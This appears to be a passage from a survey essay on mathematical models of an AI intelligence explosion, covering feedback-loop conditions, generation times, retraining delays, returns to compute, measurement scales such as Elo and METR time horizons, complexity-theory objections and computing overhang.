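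In the paper's basic model, algorithmic efficiency affects the rate of new discoveries through two feedback loops. Existing algorithms directly make further improvements easier or harder to find, as in the original Jones equation. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, which speeds up research. The strength of each loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If the two strengths add up to more than 1, efficiency grows at an increasing percentage rate even with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration.

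Suppose that 1% more efficiency directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%. Suppose it also makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%. The second loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the total is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, the same as p in the first case above, where 1 − β was 0.5 and λ was 0.6. If the direct effect were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the total would be 0.8 and growth would slow down.

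An advantage of this method is that it only requires measuring how much research speeds up when AI gets slightly better, without deciding how many human researchers an AI system is worth. The total could be above 1 even with AI doing only some of the work, provided that small improvements in AI sped up research a great deal.

An elasticity measured today may not last, however. If people remain essential for some tasks, or if research needs more experiments than the computers can run, the feedback loop weakens as other inputs become abundant. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which is much narrower than what Good described. Self-sustaining acceleration could begin and end without coming close to an explosion in their sense.

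### Revenue and chips

AI companies increase their compute over time. More capable AI brings in more money, which buys more chips, and companies can use those chips to train better models, run more AI researchers or carry out more experiments. More output then leads to more researchers again, restoring the link that broke in Kremer's model.

When several quantities grow at once, adding up the original loops no longer works. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derived a general condition for explosive growth, meaning growth that is faster than exponential. They modelled research as a network in which discoveries in one field, such as chip design, help research in others. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

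For the simpler diagram in Cunningham and colleagues, the condition is that three terms add up to more than 1. The following example uses invented numbers. It starts with the case that failed above, in which the direct effect of existing algorithms is 0.2, and assumes that AI that is 1% more capable brings in 0.1% more revenue, that 1% more training compute makes AI 2% more capable, and that 1% more compute for running AI researchers and experiments speeds up discovery by 0.4%.

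| Feedback loop | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms make AI better at research | 2 × 0.3 ÷ 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Revenue buys compute for training | 0.1 × 2 | 0.20 |
| Revenue buys compute for research | 2 × 0.1 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.05 |

The 0.8 is 1 minus the direct effect of 0.2, so it equals β, and the first term is r, or 0.6 ÷ 0.8. In this example, growth from software alone would slow, but adding quite weak economic loops would make it accelerate. The calculation assumes that stocks of compute and data build up in proportion to revenue.

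The same loops can describe the whole economy or a single company. A company can buy more chips as its revenue grows, long before AI has any visible effect on national output. But AI companies currently get much of their money from investors rather than customers, so their spending depends on what investors expect. It could fall sharply if investors lost confidence, even while the technology was still improving.

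Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. When AI did all software research and just 5% of the work in other fields, the model reached a singularity within six years. They found that hard-to-replace inputs need not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The finding depends heavily on that speed, and nobody knows how quickly AI will take over the tasks that are hardest to automate. The simulation is better evidence that modest help from other fields can matter than that a singularity will arrive by any particular date.

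Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself. The chance is about 50% for the software loop, about 65% for the loop in which AI designs better chips, and about 80% for the loop in which AI helps to produce more chips. All three loops together are more likely to sustain acceleration than any one alone.

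The feedback loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest. New software can spread to a company's computers in hours, while a new chip design takes much longer to reach production and a chip factory takes years to build. An economy could therefore have enough feedback to accelerate for decades without the sudden change that Good's word "explosion" suggests.

### Acceleration in only some abilities

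The software loop requires AI to become better at AI research, but not at anything else. Chalmers had already raised the possibility of such an uneven explosion, and Cunningham and colleagues model it by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy. Only the narrow capabilities are part of the loop.

Broad capabilities may still improve as a side effect, but whether they accelerate depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to them. Suppose the total strength of the loops is 1.1, so that efficiency is accelerating. If every 1% rise in efficiency also weakens the carry-over by 0.2%, the total for broad capabilities is only 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, and their growth slows. This could happen if practical skills need data that better algorithms can't replace.

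A narrow acceleration would probably extend beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to include other work whose results a computer can check easily, such as much of mathematics and programming. It might also spread further, because an AI system trying to improve its score on a narrow test could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

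Even within AI research, AI may be good at improving some parts of a system but poor at improving others. For example, training a model might involve two steps, each using half of the compute, with AI able to improve only the second. Making that step a thousand times as efficient would make the whole process just under twice as efficient, and no further work on it could push the gain past a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of progress a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also learns to improve the first step.

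Some parts also have little room to improve. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by many factors of ten and may have much further to go. AI will probably help most at first where testing a change is quick and takes little compute, such as in speeding up existing code. Testing a new neural network design takes much more compute because it requires training the network.

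## How long each turn of the loop takes

Training a network also takes time, which the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p leaves out. In the equation, every gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to build an idea into a working system before that system can help with the next idea. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the "generation time" and shows that growth can reach infinity only if this time shrinks towards zero.

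Feedback between a microphone and a speaker also comes in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, each increase in volume takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone. These steps are short enough that a continuous equation describes the noise well. The steps in AI research can last months or years, so a continuous equation can be badly wrong.

### Doublings that take half as long

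One of Ord's examples simplifies a model from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). As in Yudkowsky's early argument from Moore's law, AI researchers speed up the computers they run on, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the computers become infinitely fast.

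Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because somebody has to make and install the new chips. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it takes a month, and so does every doubling after it. After four years the computers are 64 times as fast as they were at the start, and after five years they are about 260,000 times as fast. This is very fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth, so the speed is finite on every date.

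Solomonoff himself didn't believe in the infinity. He most doubted the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially, since this had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor.

### What a singularity requires

Let Aₙ be a system's ability after n turns of the loop, ΔAₙ the amount that the next turn adds, and Tₙ the time that turn n takes. Ord proves the following theorem:

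A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

For A to become infinite in finite time, the generation times must add up to a finite total and the gains to an infinite one. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many turns can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise by more than that total. But if the times have a finite total and the gains don't, infinitely many turns finish before some date, and together they raise A past every finite level.

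Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose every turn takes a year and adds A² to ability, A. Starting from 1, ability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. By the fifth year it is doubling about every five weeks, and the doubling time keeps falling towards zero. There is still no singularity, because only one turn finishes each year. By contrast, the continuous equation dA/dt = A², with the same starting value, reaches infinity at the end of the first year.

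The generation time doesn't have to halve at every turn for a singularity to occur. Ord credits Moravec with noticing that it is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first. If the first generation takes two years, infinitely many generations then take about 3.3 years in total. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite and there is no singularity.

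Ord also compares two extreme cases. In the first, turn n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then, early in the third year, to a number with 620 digits. But A never becomes infinite, because the lengths of the turns, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, have no finite sum. In the second, turn n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This ends in a singularity after about 100 years, but halfway there A is still only about 70, so anyone afraid of an intelligence explosion should much prefer the second case.

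### Between exponential and infinite

Under the power law from earlier sections, growth faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that lowering the exponent toward 1 delays the singularity, which disappears only when the exponent reaches 1. If A starts at 1 and k is 1, an exponent of 1 + 1/n puts the singularity at time n, so an exponent of 1.01 puts it at time 100 and an exponent of 1.001 at time 1,000.

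Growth can also outrun every exponential without reaching infinity, as in the example with a logarithm from Sandberg's survey. Ord uses a slightly simpler equation:

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A grows, so A eventually overtakes any exponential. But log A itself grows only exponentially, so A is always finite. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, A goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, then 10¹⁶.

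There is a general test for any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

This integral is finite for A² and infinite for A log A.

Growth of this kind could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred an equation of this form because it avoids infinite knowledge. Ord admits that this growth rate is a narrow target, since slight duplication of work or a slight increase in difficulty would slow growth below it. Growth can also easily exceed it. In Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), knowledge grows exponentially if computing power is proportional to knowledge. But if the power of each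 computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, and knowledge becomes infinite.

When improvements come in steps, a much wider range of conditions produces growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. If the generation time has any minimum, even a second, all faster-than-exponential growth is of this kind. So if an intelligence explosion does happen, this is the form to expect.

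### From seconds to decades

Ord says real generation times vary widely. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, in seconds. Better methods of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, take months. A successor to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

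The shortest loops probably can't run away by themselves, because they improve only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will soon run out of useful changes if the model inside stays the same. Physics also sets a minimum time for any loop that has to send signals or observe the world. Sandberg (2018) found that computing is far from its physical speed limits, but that communication and sensing have reached theirs.

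Training runs are the most important case for software. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put the training time of a leading model at about three months, with one to two years between major releases. When software efficiency doubles, developers can train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. Forethought's central guess was that efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Halving the training time as well takes a sixth doubling, so progress still accelerates, but about 20% more slowly.

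This assumes that developers shorten training runs gradually as AI takes over the research. If automation comes suddenly, while runs are still long, the delay is much greater. Forethought modelled this case with software whose efficiency initially doubles roughly every month. The table gives the number of months until the model reaches infinity.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run lasts 30 days | First training run lasts 100 days |
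|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

These models all reach infinity because they have no minimum training time. In reality there probably is a minimum, because training adjusts a network in a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the last, so adding chips helps only up to a point. Forethought assumed that developers could spread the work over enough chips, and accepted that retraining would slow an explosion much more if they couldn't. Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving a finished model with better tools, fine-tuning or more efficient ways of running it. How far such improvements could go without a new model is uncertain, and Forethought left them out of its estimates of the delay.

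### Ceilings and phases

A minimum generation time limits how fast ability can grow. There may also be limits on how far it can grow, and Ord lists several. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, could lose an unfair game and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. The available energy and matter might impose a lower ceiling, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars and reaching the others would be slow. The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use compute much less efficiently than some unknown design. Training data may lack knowledge that people never write down. The process could also stall earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that started it.

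An intelligence explosion could end far below the near-omniscience people sometimes assume if one of the lower ceilings applies, and two explosions that started from different kinds of AI could end at different levels. For software alone, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the distance to the ceiling at 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

Ord combines the ceiling with the minimum generation time to describe an explosion in four phases:

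1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work. The generation time falls towards machine speed, so the growth rate rises.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and ability grows exponentially again at a much higher rate.
4. Ability approaches the ceiling and levels off.

A hyperbola might fit the data very well while AI is taking over the work, then fail as soon as the time per turn stops falling. Growth would then return to exponential only if each turn improved ability by the same percentage, which Ord finds plausible but doesn't try to establish. If research gets harder quickly enough, the gain per turn will shrink and growth will slow immediately. If better AI gets more out of each turn, growth could stay faster than exponential until it nears the ceiling.

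### Delay and difficulty in one model

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats AI progress rather like an epidemic, which spreads if each infected person infects more than one other. He asks whether a small improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger or smaller improvement one development cycle later. The answer depends on a reproduction number:

R = χa/σ

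Here, *a* measures how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of this gain that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which research gets harder as AI improves. The effects of an improvement grow from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The condition R > 1 is close to the one Cunningham and colleagues derived for self-sustaining acceleration.

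The length of the cycle doesn't appear in the formula, so it affects how fast improvements can amplify but not whether they do. However many chips and researchers a company has, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the limit is a factor of 2.25 a year. In the simplest version of the model, extra money speeds up progress without changing R, so rapid progress doesn't show that R is above 1. R could also pass 1 some time before anyone noticed an acceleration.

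The amplification eventually ends because research gets harder. As AI nears the limit of what one method can achieve, σ rises without bound and R falls back below 1. A new method could raise that limit and start another burst.

Burtsev simulated this with a six-month delay. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broadly competent AI, halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence 80% of the way there. He set the underlying pace so that AGI would take 24 years without feedback.

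| Strength of feedback, a | Highest value of R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

The dates mean little, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ, and the 24 years come from surveys that put AGI around 2050. The comparisons are more useful. Even feedback too weak to amplify anything brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. The strongest feedback cuts the time to AGI by a factor of about five, but cuts the gap between AGI and superintelligence by a factor of 160. People who disagree only moderately about when AGI will arrive could therefore disagree far more about how soon superintelligence will follow.

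Burtsev also considers several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. The pair then has an R of 1.1, so progress amplifies across both, though it would not in either alone. This fits Hanson's expectation of shared growth better than Yudkowsky's picture of one project racing ahead. In Burtsev's scenarios, laboratories that exchange ideas freely get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years and secretive ones in 6.1, even though the open group puts in 20% less effort. But he chose the strength of the exchange, so the result shows only that sharing could matter this much.

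### Fast growth without a singularity

A minimum generation time makes a mathematical singularity impossible, but it may not delay an explosion by much. In the example with monthly doublings, suppose computers can become at most a million times as fast as at the start. They reach that limit just before the end of year 4 without the one-month minimum, and early in year 6 with it.

Growth can be dangerous even if it doesn't accelerate. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the curve otherwise kept its shape, each year would bring a decade of progress. Each new model would also be a bigger jump from the last, leaving less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately capable systems. Sandberg warned that people can lose control of processes that change faster than they can follow. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about institutions,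 which were designed for much slower change.

It would also be hard to tell from the data what kind of growth was happening. If an AI measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but would never become infinite. Many people who saw the first three months would still expect a singularity. Ord shows that no finite number of measurements can show which kind of growth it is without assumptions about the shape of the curve. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how much faster the loop could still get.

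Solomonoff thought infinity was "a bit high", but he expected the scientific community, including machines, to grow at least a hundredfold within about eleven years after machines matched the human computer science community. He compared the effect to receiving a century of advances, from aeroplanes and quantum mechanics to lasers and computers, in a single year. This comparison assumes that a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries a hundred times as fast. If λ is 0.6, they would make discoveries about 16 times as fast, and the same century of advances would take a little over six years.

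## What more computing power buys

With a hundred times as much computing power, a company could run a hundred times as many machine researchers, or run the same ones a hundred times as fast. Neither change would obviously make any one researcher more intelligent, but according to the singularity hypothesis, the process ends with something far more intelligent than people.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

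In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that he saw no reason to believe in the singularity. He listed domed cities, jet packs and nuclear-powered cars, which people had imagined when he was a child but never got. He added that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". The failed predictions are weak evidence, since anyone could list as many forecasts that came true. His point about processing power is stronger, because Kurzweil based his dates on calculations per second, and a fast computer doesn't think without a suitable program.

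Marcus Hutter, who works on mathematical definitions of intelligence, separated speed from intelligence more carefully in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), one of the replies to Chalmers. He imagined a society of simulated people in a simulated world. If the simulation moves to computers twice as fast, the inhabitants notice nothing, because their clocks speed up along with their thoughts. An outsider would see them get through two years of history in one. Repeated doublings would produce a speed explosion, but nobody inside would be any cleverer. In *Hutter on Singularity*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reported that Hutter wasn't sure whether a mind could be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to faster, but was sure there was plenty of room for improvement overall.

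In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) used Vinge's example of a dog to make the same point. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and Walsh doubted that a higher clock speed could replace them. He expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, but not a runaway increase in their intelligence.

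This is a good argument against running a fixed program faster, but developers also use extra compute to train larger neural networks on more data, which produces a different program. In his own article, Walsh describes how neural networks started breaking records in speech recognition once they were bigger, and he quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun saying that the earlier ones "were not big enough". More compute gave those networks abilities that the smaller ones would not have had at any speed.

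### Exponential inputs and linear gains

Thorstad accepts that more hardware brings more ability, but argues that it brings too little. He writes that exponential growth in computing power has led to linear gains at best on almost any measure of performance. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power adds one unit of intelligence. A machine at 10 units then needs ten billion times as much computing power to reach 20, and a further hundred billion billion times as much to reach 40. Exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow much faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth would require it to grow faster still.

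His main evidence comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which collects records of computing power and performance for five tasks.

| Task | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation in performance that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
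| Weather forecasting | Error in temperature three days ahead | a third of a degree Fahrenheit less | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration | BP's success rate in exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% |

Two of these tasks, chess and weather forecasting, show why the gains take so much computing power. A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. With ten possible moves each time, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and doubling its resolution takes about eight times as much computation. The American weather service cut its three-day temperature error from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, and its computing power grew almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

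The evidence is much thinner for the other tasks. Only five protein-folding programs had usable data on computing power, and one of them, AlphaFold 2, had a new design as well as more hardware. The oil result comes from one company, because the records of three others were too sparse or erratic.

Even for chess, the records don't cleanly separate the effects of hardware and software, since both improved over the same decades. Any gain from better algorithms that arrived with faster machines looks like a gain from the machines. Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power did cause the improvement, because engineers test its effect before buying it. Deep Blue's designers, for example, expected a machine ten times as fast to gain about 200 rating points. At that rate, hardware would account for about three-quarters of the average yearly improvement in chess programs since 1957.

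Katja Grace gave software more credit in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a study of chess, Go, factoring large numbers, logic problems, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. For chess, her noisy data were consistent with an even split. Progress was mostly smooth from year to year. If software supplied up to half of the gains, the returns to hardware alone are even lower than the table suggests, which strengthens Thorstad's argument.

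Thorstad anticipates the reply that gains slowed instead because each improvement was harder to find than the last. He answers that this would only replace one problem with another, which seems right, since either would prevent a runaway. He also challenges anyone who thinks these are poor measures of intelligence to supply better ones that grow exponentially.

### A logarithm in disguise

Supplying such a measure is easier than it sounds. In January 2018, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against the singularity in a series of posts for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. He showed that the ratings of chess programs had risen in a remarkably straight line for more than thirty years, although both computers and algorithms were improving exponentially. Readers objected that the straight line came from the rating system, and in *Singularity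 Skepticism 3* (2018) he agreed that the same progress could be redrawn as an exponential.

An Elo rating is a logarithmic measure of playing strength. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should take 64% of the points in a match, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters. We could instead give each player a strength equal to 10^(Elo/400), so that a player with ten times an opponent's strength should take ten points for every one the opponent takes. The two systems predict the same results, but a program that gains 50 Elo points a year improves linearly on the first scale and exponentially, by 33% a year, on the second.

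The result from Thompson and colleagues changes in the same way. A gain of 242 points multiplies a program's strength by about four, so strength grows roughly as computing power raised to the exponent 0.6. Returns still diminish, but exponential growth in computing power now produces exponential growth in strength.

Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's classes of player are evenly spaced, 200 points apart. One reader replied that we know only how players rank, so any number attached to them is arbitrary. Felten thought this was arguably true of chess but not of tasks such as recognising images, where the error rate is a natural measure. But even with an error rate, improvement can be measured in different ways. A program that goes from 2% errors to 1% has improved by one percentage point or has become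 twice as reliable.

Thorstad's other argument about hardware has the same problem. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He asks anyone who makes such a claim to explain what they mean by "intelligent" and why that kind of intelligence would bring godlike powers. That is a fair demand, but the claim that intelligence has grown only linearly depends just as much on a scale. Walsh, who is on Thorstad's side, acknowledged that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure intelligence by its logarithm.

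The growth equation for AI research avoids some of this trouble, because compute and algorithmic efficiency have units that nobody has to invent. What matters there is how much faster research goes when a system has more of them. Felten's own calculation shows how easily the answer can change. He supposed that designing machines is like chess, so that skill at design rises only with the logarithm of a machine's intelligence, I. If intelligence grows at a speed proportional to that skill, then:

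dI/dt = k log I

Growth is then barely faster than linear, and there is no explosion. But this equation also assumes that a given level of skill adds a fixed *amount* of intelligence each year. Engineers have more often improved chips and algorithms by a *percentage* each year, at least while research effort was growing. In that case, the same logarithmic skill gives:

dI/dt = kI log I

This is the curve from Ord's paper that outgrows every exponential. If both versions start at I = 10 and initially grow by 10% a year, intelligence after a century is about 200 in the first and a 77-digit number in the second. Chess can't show which version is closer to the truth, because chess programs don't design their successors. The estimates of returns to research are much better evidence, despite their wide ranges.

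Both chess scales have a ceiling, because every position has a best move and no player can do better than always finding it. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at a rating of about 3600, only 100 points above AlphaZero, DeepMind's program at the time. The ability to design machines presumably has a ceiling too, but we can't infer from chess where it is.

### Language models

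Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured what more compute does for the kind of AI that developers now build. They trained many models to predict the next word in a text and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts. When neither the size of the model nor the amount of data was a limit, the loss followed a simple formula:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

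Ten times as much training compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Thorstad points out that such a relationship falls short of the proportional returns Chalmers's argument requires. He adds that, under the formulas, too little data or too small a model can hold back progress no matter how plentiful the other inputs are.

But predicting words isn't what people want from these models, and a small fall in the loss can accompany a large gain in what a model can do. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares the loss to human reaction time, which can be measured precisely and has something to do with intelligence, though someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent.

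Recent progress looks linear on one broader measure and exponential on another. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from about 50 tests into a single score. The best models' scores have risen in roughly a straight line, with one change of slope in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024, so on this scale exponential growth in compute has again produced linear gains. The time horizon, measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has grown exponentially. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half of the time.

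Lewis argues that the two graphs show the same progress on different scales. A model's time horizon doubles with roughly every additional 6% of METR's tasks that it completes, so a steady rise in the score appears as repeated doubling. He suggests that the cause lies in people, who need exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them. Treating the time horizon as a direct measure of ability leads to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a horizon of 293 minutes and the next version had one of 719, so that single update would be a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5.

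The time horizon is the exponential measure Thorstad asked for, but it doesn't refute him, because its logarithm grows linearly. His claim that hardware brings only linear gains also depends on the choice of scale. Lewis concludes that existing measures can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. A new Bayesian model for the index, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to November 2026, can't determine how much intelligence one point represents.

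Developers can also turn compute into ability by letting a model use more of it while answering a question, usually by having it write out a long chain of reasoning first. Tillman (2026) thinks this has probably sped up progress in general AI capabilities. Lewis offers another explanation for the 2024 change in slope. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared at about the same time as models trained to reason, and they may exaggerate how much those models gained. Both explanations could be true, and nobody knows how much each contributed. It is clear, though, that models that can already reason do much better on hard problems when they think for longer, so Walsh's dog is a poor analogy for them.

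### Problems that resist any computer

Another objection is that some problems get harder so quickly that no growth in computing power can keep up. One example is 3-SAT, where a program must find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Checking an answer is easy, but trying every combination takes 2^n steps, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more variable in the same time.

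The technology writer Ramez Naam applied this idea to the design of minds. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as itself. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen finds this hard to make sense of, because the machine could copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent.

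Naam's idea works better if the research adds up over time. Suppose that reaching intelligence I takes Iⁿ units of work in total, and that a machine of intelligence I does I units of work a year. Then:

dI/dt = I^(2−n)/n

This is the familiar growth equation, with p = 2 − n. If n is 2, as Naam assumed, intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If n is 1, it grows exponentially, and if n is below 1, it runs away. In this model, the returns to research, r, equal 1/n, so Naam's assumption means r is 0.5. That is below the central estimate for every kind of software that Erdil and colleagues studied. He could still be right about AI, but complexity theory doesn't determine the value of n.

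Gwern also disputes almost every step of a more general version of the argument. In this version, intelligent agents mostly face problems in the hardest classes, so a superhuman machine could solve only slightly larger problems than people can. The rewards would also be only slightly larger, and the machine would not change the world much.

The theory is mostly about finding exact answers in the worst case, which people seldom need. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, can take an enormous amount of computing. But by 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. The theory also ignores constant factors, so two programs can face the same limit even if one is a thousand times as fast. Small advantages can also accumulate. Gwern calculates that a chess program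 expected to take 94% of the points against Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history, would win 99.8% of five-game matches against him.

He also uses brains as an example. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less ability than the one before, but together they were still enough to take people to the Moon.

Chess is the clearest counterexample to the general argument. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. Machines still beat every human on the ordinary board, because they needed only to play better than people, who face the same difficulty. Walsh acknowledged that AI programs often get around worst-case limits with good shortcuts. His more cautious claim, that some problems will be too hard even for a superhuman intelligence,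 is true, but it doesn't imply that the limit is near human ability.

Gwern had also warned that many results in complexity theory depend on conjectures that might be false. In October 2026 one of the most important, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. An AI system at OpenAI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core an internal Claude model had found with no human input.

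The title of Anthropic's paper means that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. With a hypothetical running time of 2^√n, a computer that could just manage 10,000 variables would gain about 200 more each time its speed doubled, instead of the one it would gain with 2^n. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis or its stronger version, which is also false. Anyone who used those proofs to argue that AI progress will stall now needs different proofs.

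The argument still has some support, because no one has settled whether P equals NP. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems whose answers an algorithm can check that quickly. If P and NP differ, as most researchers have long believed, 3-SAT still takes longer than any fixed power of n in the worst case, though less than exponential time. Results that never depended on the hypothesis also stand, including the theorem about chess and the proofs that no algorithm can solve certain problems at all.

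### Hardware that waits for software

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) that a computing overhang, as Muehlhauser and Salamon later called it, could make a sudden jump more likely, even though poor returns to hardware might seem to make one less likely.

Suppose a computer powerful enough for a human-level mind costs a million dollars, but nobody knows how to write the program. If someone writes it immediately, a million dollars buys one machine researcher. If it takes twenty years, and the price of computing halves every two years, the same money buys about a thousand. With λ at 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 60 times as fast, provided they had enough of the other things research requires, such as compute for experiments. So the later the software arrives, the more abrupt the change would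 be. If the obstacle is hardware instead, the first human-level programs would be slow or expensive, and their effects would spread gradually as prices fell.

Events since 2010 look more like the gradual case. Developers have bought chips as fast as they could, and AI has become more capable as they used them, so they don't have decades' worth of idle hardware.

But large-scale training creates its own overhang, because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), while running the model takes about two. A company that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days could therefore use the same chips to generate about 450 billion tokens a day. If a machine researcher used a million tokens a day, the chips could run 450,000 of them. The real number would be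 lower, since chips usually work less efficiently when running a model than when training it, and customers would want some of the capacity.

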